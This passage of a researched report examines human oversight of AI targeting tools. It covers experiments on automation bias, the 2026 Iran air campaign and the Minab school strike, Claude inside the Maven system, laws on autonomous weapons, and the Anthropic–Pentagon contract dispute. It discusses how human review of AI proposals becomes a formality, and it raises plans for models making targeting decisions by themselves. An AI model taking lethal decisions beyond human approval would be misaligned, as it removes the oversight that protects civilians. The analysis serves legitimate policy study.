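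It is unclear why the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the civilians did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. In their analysis, neither a person's background in AI nor their practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice. West Point also selects its students, and only 45% of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course credit. The civilians had taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that this timing matters little because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI.

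The participants also worked under easier conditions than a targeting analyst does. The survey took about 12 minutes, nobody was tired or in danger, and the evidence was a picture that people could compare with a guide. Everyone had to give an answer before seeing the advice. An analyst who starts from the machine's proposal has no earlier judgement to defend, and might defer to it more often than the cadets did.

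### Higher stakes and less time

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a harder task and told participants that mistakes could kill children. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer, and they decided whether to fire a missile.

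In the first experiment, 135 people reversed their identifications 58% of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In the second, 423 people online did so 67% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, below the 50% expected by chance. The researchers had programmed the robot to say at the start that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference, since people still reversed 65% of their answers when the disagreement appeared as plain text.

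These rates count only disagreements, so they can't be compared directly with the much lower rates in the aircraft test. Horowitz and Kahn's participants in that test changed 23% of their answers over all advised rounds. If the advice contradicted them about half the time, they changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements. People in the drone task also could not check the advice, because the evidence was no longer on the screen. Someone who was unsure of their memory and did not know that the robot's answers were random could reasonably follow it.

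Military cadets can also be easy to sway when the question has no checkable answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with a robot or a human adviser in a command-post simulation. They then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The proportion was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

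The study had no group that answered again without advice, so cadets may have changed some answers because they were asked three times. It also can't show whether cadets catch errors, because neither choice was wrong. But an officer who weighs civilian deaths against military advantage faces a question more like this one than the one in the aircraft test.

Evidence on time pressure is mixed. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and better-hidden aircraft. In an experiment on AI advice in pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but moved people's answers closer to the AI's, so their mistakes were more serious when the AI was wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that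 warns doctors about drug errors, found that interruptions and more complex cases did not affect automation bias.

### Why a better tool may get less checking

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. When a tool is nearly always right, the effort of checking it is nearly always wasted, so people check less and miss the rare mistake.

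Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, puts this into a simple model. A reviewer can accept the tool's answer or pay a cost *C* to find out the truth, where *C* is measured against the value of a correct decision. If the tool's output implies a probability *P* that, for example, a truck is military, the reviewer checks only when

C < P < 1 − C

If *C* is 0.1, a mediocre tool that gives a probability of 80% leaves enough doubt to justify a check, so the reviewer finds the right answer. With a better tool that gives 92%, the reviewer approves the truck without checking and is wrong eight times in a hundred. Combined accuracy is therefore perfect with a useless tool, because the reviewer checks everything, but it falls as the tool improves and recovers as it approaches perfection. The model assumes that checking always reveals the truth, which is far from true in war.

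Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each review 44 job applications. Those given the better AI spent less time on each application and judged candidates less accurately than those given the weaker AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect, which suggests that experience alone is not a reliable safeguard.

The result does not hold everywhere. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a more reliable aid made people more accurate on difficult tasks but made no difference on easy ones. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues asked 193 people to choose uncrewed vehicles for missions with help from software that was 65% or 90% reliable. Among people who could see how the software had calculated its scores, those with the less reliable version rejected 76% of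 its wrong recommendations, while those with the more reliable version rejected 65%. With a simpler display, reliability made no significant difference.

Less checking also doesn't cancel the benefit of a better tool. If one tool is wrong in 350 of 1,000 proposals and reviewers catch 76% of its errors, 84 errors get through. If a better tool is wrong in 100 and reviewers catch 65%, 35 get through. An army would lose that gain if it used the better tool to process 2,400 proposals in the time it once spent on 1,000.

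### Remedies that researchers have measured

Designers have tried to help reviewers by showing them more information. In 2017, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concluded that the remedies tested until then had "produced little success". Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested two of the most popular remedies on 131 students in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). The task resembled Gegoff's, with 25 seconds per decision and software that was right 75% of the time. One remedy displayed the software's reasoning. The other, shown to about half of the students, was a label indicating whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident.

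| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 86% | 72% |
| Display of the reasoning | 91% | 73% |
| Label "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |
| Label "highly confident" | 91% | 64% |

Showing the software's reasoning made people faster and more willing to accept good advice, but they caught almost no additional errors. A commander who judged the display by speed and overall accuracy would call it a success, although it added almost no protection against a wrong target. The confidence labels brought no net gain, even though they reflected real differences in accuracy. The software was right in 90% of the "highly confident" cases and 60% of the others. People relaxed when they saw high confidence, so they missed more of the errors in those cases.

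Warning people that a system makes errors may do more to make them check its advice than telling them they are responsible for the decision. In *Check the box!*, a study of software for choosing job candidates, participants who were warned about errors clicked on detailed information an average of 22 times, compared with about 15 for those told they were responsible and 12 for the control group. People need to look at the details to catch errors, but more clicks do not guarantee that they catch more.

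Holbrook and colleagues point to another remedy, making people think before they see the AI's recommendation or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance, though the task was planning healthy meals. The aircraft tests made everyone answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, so they had no comparison group for measuring how much this helps. In target review, an analyst would get the video or intercepts without the software's label, which would lose some of the speed armies buy the software for.

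Switching the software off from time to time may not restore a reviewer's independence. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kinds of errors after they stopped using it. An analyst who has learned from a system what a suspicious pattern looks like may later confirm that system's mistakes in good faith.

### When review is a real check

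In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which exhaustion, for example, can undermine), and the motivation to do the job properly. A rule that a person must approve each attack provides only the power to intervene.

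The experiments suggest that the main weakness in human review is often the reviewer's lack of knowledge. People caught errors when they could work out the answer from the available evidence, and deferred to the advice when they could not. The Patriot crews of 2003 had little such evidence, and the officer in Gaza who spent about 20 seconds on each target consulted little of it. Slower review would have helped him only if he had used the time to examine more evidence.

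Having more AI outputs to check reduces reviewers' motivation as well as the time they have for each one. In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Analysts reviewing hundreds of proposed targets a day have a similar task, and their superiors may also be asking for more targets.

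Armed forces could assess their own reviewers, but they would need to know how many proposals were wrong as well as how many were refused. A reviewer who rejects 5% of proposals is doing well if 5% are wrong, but badly if 30% are. James Andreasen has suggested feeding decoys and outdated tracks into exercises, so that the organisers would know which proposals the reviewers should have refused.

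## AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war, 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. American forces had used the Maven Smart System in exercises and smaller attacks, and now they relied on it for a whole air war. On the first day they hit more than 1,000 targets. That day one of their missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Supporters of the software credited it with the pace of the bombing, while critics suspected it had selected the school as a target.

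### How fast the bombing was

CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and Israel more than 750. The American pace then slowed, picked up between the seventh and tenth days, and settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. The White House claimed more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). That averages about 340 a day.

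Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) compares the opening days with official counts from earlier wars.

| Campaign | Attacker | Targets hit | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2026 | United States | more than 2,000 | first 4 days | 500 |
| Iran, 2026 | Israel | about 2,000 | first 4 days | 500 |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel | 900 | 12 days | 75 |
| Yemen, 2025 | United States | more than 1,000 | 52 days | just under 20 |
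| Lebanon, 2024 | Israel | 1,600 | first day | 1,600 |
| Gaza, 2023 | Israel | 11,000 | to 1 November | 440–480, depending on the starting date |
| Islamic State, 2014–15 | US-led coalition | just over 3,000 | first 6 months | about 17 |

The pace that Airwars calls a record combines American and Israeli strikes. Separately, each country hit about as many targets a day as Israel had in Gaza, and Israel hit more targets on its first day in Lebanon than the United States did on its first day in Iran. The pace was still unusually high by American standards, at about 25 times that of the Yemen campaign a year earlier.

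These counts are rough because one target may take several strikes, one strike may use several bombs, and armies have no common standard for what to publish. The Israeli figure for 2026 is Airwars' own estimate, which assumes that Israel kept up the pace of 500 targets a day that it announced for the first day. CSIS gives a higher number for that day.

### Prepared lists, aircraft and software

CSIS's guide to Maven describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before the system existed, but gives no source for the earlier figure. The tenfold figure may come from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produced Maven's computer vision. CSIS reports that in Manson's book, this official says computer vision makes targeting ten times as fast and language models add a further fivefold gain. But targeting ten times as fast does not mean that an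 air force hits ten times as many targets.

The Americans worked from a list that Central Command had kept for years, so they did not have to find 1,000 targets in a day. Staff added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Software may have suggested some of these, and it probably helped staff match so many targets with aircraft and missiles at once. Israel's attack on Lebanon followed a similar pattern, with 1,600 targets on the first day and 280 on a day later that week.

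Earlier wars also make the tenfold figure doubtful. The US military said it used roughly twice as much firepower in the first 24 hours in Iran as in the first 24 hours in Iraq in 2003. Firepower is not the same as the number of targets hit, but an air force that could deliver half as much without Maven was probably not limited to 100 targets a day. Central Command also had Maven during the 2025 Yemen campaign, when it hit fewer than 20 targets a day. Since it had the software in both Yemen and Iran, most of the difference in targets hit per day must come from the orders, the forces sent and the number of targets available.

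Munitions explain some of the later changes in pace. At first the Americans needed long-range missiles, which cost about $3.5 million each. At one missile per target, hitting 1,000 targets a day would cost $3.5 billion. Once the bombing had weakened Iran's air defences, aircraft could fly over the country and drop guided bombs that cost less than $100,000 each. CSIS links this change to the busier period between the seventh and tenth days. After that, aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. CSIS also thinks the original target list was running out, and that staff needed time to identify and confirm new targets and plan the attacks.

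That last explanation is hard to reconcile with the largest claims for Maven. If the system could produce 1,000 sound targets a day, the end of the old list would not have slowed the bombing. If aircraft and munitions were the limit, producing targets faster would have made little difference. The slower phase may be better evidence for the software than the first day, because hitting 300 to 500 targets a day after using up much of a prepared list is impressive when Israel's system produced 100 a day in 2021. But nobody has published how many of the later targets were new, and how many were left over from the old list or had already been attacked.

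Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon office that runs Maven, told Congress in May that the system had enabled the 13,000 strikes and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same testimony (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026), he said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. He doesn't define either interval, and they can't both describe the same step. Stanley was asking for money to extend the system to three million users. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when the news agency AFP asked how Maven had performed in the war (Pigman, *AI at war*, 2026).

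### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once been part of the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which shows that a wall was built between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and that Google Earth showed a play area by 2017. The school also had its own website.

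A Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school on the first day of the war. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Iranian state media gave a higher total of 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. President Trump claimed that the United States was not responsible, but within two weeks a military investigation had preliminarily concluded that it was, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

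The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the most detailed account of the cause, which comes from the Los Angeles Times. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. An automated replacement is years behind schedule.

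According to the New York Times, the images used for the target were seven years old. Their age does not fully explain the mistake, because pictures from about 2019 would already have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area. The analyst compared them with older pictures and worked out what the changes meant, but someone also had to correct the database, and the system made that unlikely.

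Trump made Iran's navy a main target of the war, but the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database, had paid more attention to Iran's missiles and to China and North Korea, according to The New York Times (2026). The bombing may therefore have included targets from a part of the database that few people had kept up to date.

Two further checks might have caught the error, but it is unclear whether anyone used either. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure for a target chosen in advance. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they see something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. The other check, target vetting, tests whether the underlying intelligence is accurate,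 but American doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

### Whether AI played a part

Investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign, also blame the people who built the list. Klare reports that staff had added the school to an "AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision", but also says it is unclear whether AI played any role.

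The human explanation fits the known facts better. The building had been in the database as a military site since before the war, so no software had to propose it. American forces had also made similar mistakes when no chatbot was involved. Lawfare cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified.

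AI may still have played a smaller part. Maven may have displayed the old database entry on its map, and its recommender may have ranked the site or suggested the weapon. Someone may have asked a language model to summarise the file. No public account establishes whether any of this happened. If Maven did show the site as a naval building, the wrong record would have looked the same as a correct one.

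Speed can also make an outdated target list more dangerous, whoever compiled it. Suppose one entry in 500 is a school or clinic recorded as a barracks. An air force that hits 20 targets a day would hit such a site about every 25 days, which leaves time to investigate the first mistake before making the second. At 1,000 targets a day, it would hit about two on the first day.

AI might also have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that it was unlikely to make this error, because an internet search or a closer comparison of images would have revealed the school. Some targeting experts want software to check every target against public services such as Google Maps. That seems worth doing, because even if the software flagged one target in ten, staff would have only 100 sites to investigate out of 1,000. But the check works only if someone connects it to the target database and acts on the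 results. The 2019 note shows that the military could detect the change and still bomb the school.

The official inquiry moved slowly. The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the Pentagon was "coming to an end" of the investigation, according to Bloomberg's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). An official later told CNN that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years. In early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings. Yet an official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July, as Stewart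 and Ali report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. This criticism applies whether a person or a program put the school on the list.

### What Claude added to Maven

People suspected AI partly because Maven now contained a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and Anthropic was the first leading AI company to have its models running there. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude hours before the bombing began. But removing it from the Pentagon's systems would take months, and in April Maven still relied on it for its language-model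 functions.

The language model lets an analyst type questions as well as use Maven's map and ranked options. In a demonstration Palantir published in 2023, a user asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives information and several proposed courses of action, and develops one of them in the same window. Klare describes officers asking for lists of a certain kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

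The simplest job sources describe is scanning and summarising documents. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns over time. A single detection might show a truck at a depot, while a month of them could show that trucks arrive every Thursday night. He added that the models can help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude in the Iran strikes for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

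The New York Times reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That claim is doubtful because the number matches the total of American targets that day, most of which came from the old list. Defense One (2026) cautions against treating Claude as the system behind the strikes, since it is one part of a larger platform.

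A system that doesn't create targets can still have a good deal of influence over which ones are hit. If a list contains 5,000 sites and the air force can hit 1,000 on the first day, whoever ranks the list largely decides which sites are hit that day. A model that picks out "points of interest" also affects which places an analyst examines. There is no public figure for how often officers changed the order that the system proposed.

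### Whether the platform is still narrow

Maven began as narrow AI in the strict sense, with detectors that could only find objects in video. Claude is a general-purpose model, so it doesn't fit the first half of the definition, which requires a system built for one kind of task. It may still fit the second half, since it responds to users' requests and no public account of the war describes it setting itself a task. The platform therefore has a narrow purpose, attacking targets, but contains a model that could do almost anything with text.

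This matters when a developer wants to add a new function. A vehicle detector cannot estimate which officers are likely to surrender unless someone collects examples and retrains it, whereas Claude needs only an instruction and access to the data. Claude's limits depend mostly on what its maker, the Pentagon and each user permit, and those permissions can change in an afternoon.

Testing is harder too. A developer can run a detector on 10,000 labelled images and count the errors. But experienced officers might disagree on a question like "which of these sites matters most to the enemy's air defence?", so there is no equivalent set of correct answers to test against. A summary can also be accurate in every sentence and still omit the one document that mentions a school. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that software that is trained rather than programmed behaves unpredictably outside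 its training conditions. This applies to detectors as well, but their training conditions are at least clearer.

Using one model for several jobs also weakens the checks between them. If Claude summarises the evidence about a building and then ranks the building as a target, the ranking may repeat an error in the summary. An officer might then mistake the agreement between the two for independent confirmation.

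The Pentagon is moving further from narrow software. Stanley told Congress that a separate platform for the department's staff had already deployed more than 60,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. He said some of them give guidance on the law of armed conflict. His office is also developing an "Agentic Warfighting" project with the American command in Europe. People familiar with Palantir's plans told Albergotti that language models might later plan more of an operation or even make targeting decisions by themselves. If they did, it would make little sense to call Palantir's platform narrow.

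### Who made the decisions

The military says people made every decision. Cooper said in March that AI tools helped staff sift data in seconds "so our leaders can cut through the noise". Albergotti found no sign that the armed forces or Palantir wanted to remove people from the kill chain altogether.

Critics reply that approval means little without time to think. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, fears that it "could end up just being a mere formality". Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, told The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that the software reduces tens of thousands of hours of human work to seconds and minutes. On the first day in Iran, many people shared the work of approving targets, and most of the targets had been on the list for a long time, so it is misleading to divide 24 hours by 1,000 targets and conclude that each got 86 seconds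 of review.

The US military could have staffed a proper last check. Reviewing each of 1,000 targets for an hour in the final 48 hours would have taken 63 people, each working two eight-hour shifts. In the later phase, an hour for each of 400 targets a day would have taken 50 people working one shift each. No one has published how long American reviewers spent, so the claim that they had too little time is plausible but unproven. In Gaza, by contrast, officers described their own reviews.

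A lack of time does not seem to have been the main problem at Minab. Staff had years to check the building and checked it more than once. An extra hour would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to look at a recent image or a public map.

*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight and also target at machine speed. Summers wants governments to redesign that oversight and agree in advance which judgements must stay with people. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike might still turn an ally or a local population against the country that carried it out. No fixed rule determines whether a strike is wise, so software is poorly suited to judging it, and staff in a hurry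 can easily skip the question.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, heard some of these arguments at a hearing on military AI on 16 September. The witnesses listed in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or a company that supplies it. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

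One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, later raised a different objection, telling Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Targeting software can help an air force hit more targets, but it doesn't show whether hitting them will end the war. In late November, almost nine months after the first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

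## Rules on human control of force, 2012–2026

The laws of war apply to every attack, whether a person or a machine proposed the target. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its core rules bind them as customary international law.

Distinction permits forces to aim only at military objects, fighters, and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The rules on precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

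The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about that person's status. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law-of-war manual in 2023. Neither text gives a percentage, but the presumption protects each person separately, so the average accuracy of a list can't satisfy it. In the earlier invented example, about half of the people on the full target list were members, but an officer who attacked the people added by the lowest threshold because of their scores would be attacking a group that was 93% civilian.

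The protocol also requires states to check whether a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", would break the law. This works well for a missile that stays the same for twenty years, but less well for software like the Maven Smart System. Engineers changed Maven every 90 days during its exercises, so the version lawyers approved may no longer be in use.

### Who answers for a machine's error

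A state is responsible for unlawful attacks by its armed forces, whatever equipment they used. Holding an individual responsible is harder because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. An officer who honestly and reasonably believed the software's output has probably committed no crime. Commanders can also be guilty if they did nothing about crimes they knew or should have known their subordinates were committing, but this rule does not cover software, because a program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

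In 2019 the states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed that people must remain responsible, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". That principle prevents an army from blaming its software, but it doesn't settle which person is responsible. After the Minab school strike, responsibility could have fallen on the staff who failed to update the database, the reviewers who missed the error or the commanders who set the pace. Each may have made only a small mistake. Even if no court could convict anyone, the state can still have broken the law by failing to take feasible precautions.

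### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. American diplomats said at UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term and the right level could differ between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. A commander who decides to switch on a ship's automatic defences has exercised judgement in this sense, although nobody approves the individual shots.

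Under the directive, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, need no such approval. The directive also exempts some supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent.

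All of this is policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. In January 2026 a memorandum from Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause does not guarantee suppliers that the department will follow Directive 3000.09, because a use that breaks only the directive may still be lawful.

### Talks in Geneva and votes in New York

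Most of the international effort has gone through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. They decide by consensus, so any of the 128 members can block an agreement.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions do not bind states. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. In November 2025 its disarmament committee backed a further resolution by 156 to 5. Russia voted against all three, while the United States voted for the first two and against the third.

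The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted treaty negotiations to begin by 2026, and the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was the last realistic chance to start them in time. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed talks on a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters midway through the conference week.

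*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank over the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. By Thursday evening delegates had bracketed all of the proposal's operative parts as disputed. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Under the text at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states would still "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone. The final text commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which they are supposed to finish by 2028.

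JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames the United States and Russia equally, as does Løvold's title. Løvold himself writes in more detail about Russia, which also held up the agenda on the first day. He writes that the Americans helped weaken the text earlier in the week, but not that they refused the final wording. The Associated Press story in KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* likewise reports that campaigners complained mostly of Russian obstruction. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaigners called it a two-year delay. The campaigners seem closer to the truth, since the countries that refused to negotiate in 2026 will have the same veto in 2028.

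The United States started a separate, voluntary effort in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Endorsing states promise to test their systems, train users to resist automation bias and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, which makes it broader than anything under discussion in Geneva, but it has no inspections or penalties.

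### Three systems under the rules

The directive and the Geneva talks both concern weapons that select and attack targets on their own. A decision-support system leaves the last step to a person, so it mostly falls outside both. The table applies the rules to three kinds of system: one that scores people as suspected fighters (such as Lavender), a drone with terminal guidance, and a drone that finds its own targets.

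| | Scoring system | Drone that follows a chosen target | Drone that chooses its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | Apply to each attack | Apply to each attack | Apply to each attack |
| Directive 3000.09 | Not covered | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Senior review, with exceptions |
| Instrument under discussion in Geneva | Probably outside | Probably outside | Covered |
| Political Declaration | Covered, voluntary | Covered, voluntary | Covered, voluntary |

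The scoring system may affect the most people, yet the only text that specifically covers it is voluntary. Its legality depends on what the officers do with the scores. If they investigate each person and find independent evidence, the system is a research tool. If they check only that a voice is male, as one officer in Gaza described, they have not done everything feasible to verify the target. An outsider would need the army's records to know which of these the officers did, whereas a weapon that chooses its own targets at least leaves wreckage to examine.

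When a drone can follow a chosen target by itself, the pilot must verify the target and weigh the harm to civilians before locking on, while the link still works. Once jamming cuts the link, nobody can call off the attack. The law requires calling off an attack only when that is feasible, and it has long allowed artillery shells, which nobody can recall. The pilot should therefore consider what could change in the last seconds before impact. A lone gun in a field poses little difficulty, but a truck about to enter a market might be a reason to keep manual control.

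When a drone chooses its own target, its commander must make all of these judgements at launch. The commander has to decide whether an attack on anything the software might select, anywhere the drone might fly, would be lawful. This is possible when the targets are warships in an empty stretch of sea, but over a town the commander would have to predict who will be near each vehicle an hour later.

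Some weapons fall between the second and third cases. Ukrainian investigators say that in the Zaporizhzhia attack, Russian operators chose a petrol station and left the software to pick out a propane tank. Under the American definitions, a lawyer could call that drone autonomous because the software selected the tank, or semi-autonomous because a person had selected a specific group of targets. The label would determine whether senior officials had to review the weapon.

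### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The same boundary appeared in a commercial contract. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use its model Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. They did not prohibit using Claude to help people choose targets. The Pentagon could therefore use it inside Maven during the Iran war without breaking either prohibition, as long as people made the decisions.

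The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

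Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon mainly argued that a private company should not restrict the armed forces beyond what the law requires. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had suggested that the department call it in real time to request exceptions, and that an executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. He feared the company might disable or alter the model during a war. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank close to Trump, similarly defends the department, arguing that a supplier that reserves control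 over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether its product will work when troops need it.

The department's spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, denied any wish to build autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", something Anthropic had forbidden. The two sides may therefore have agreed about present practice on weapons and disagreed about who could make it binding. The Pentagon could change its own policy at any time, but would have needed Anthropic's consent to change the contract.

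The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

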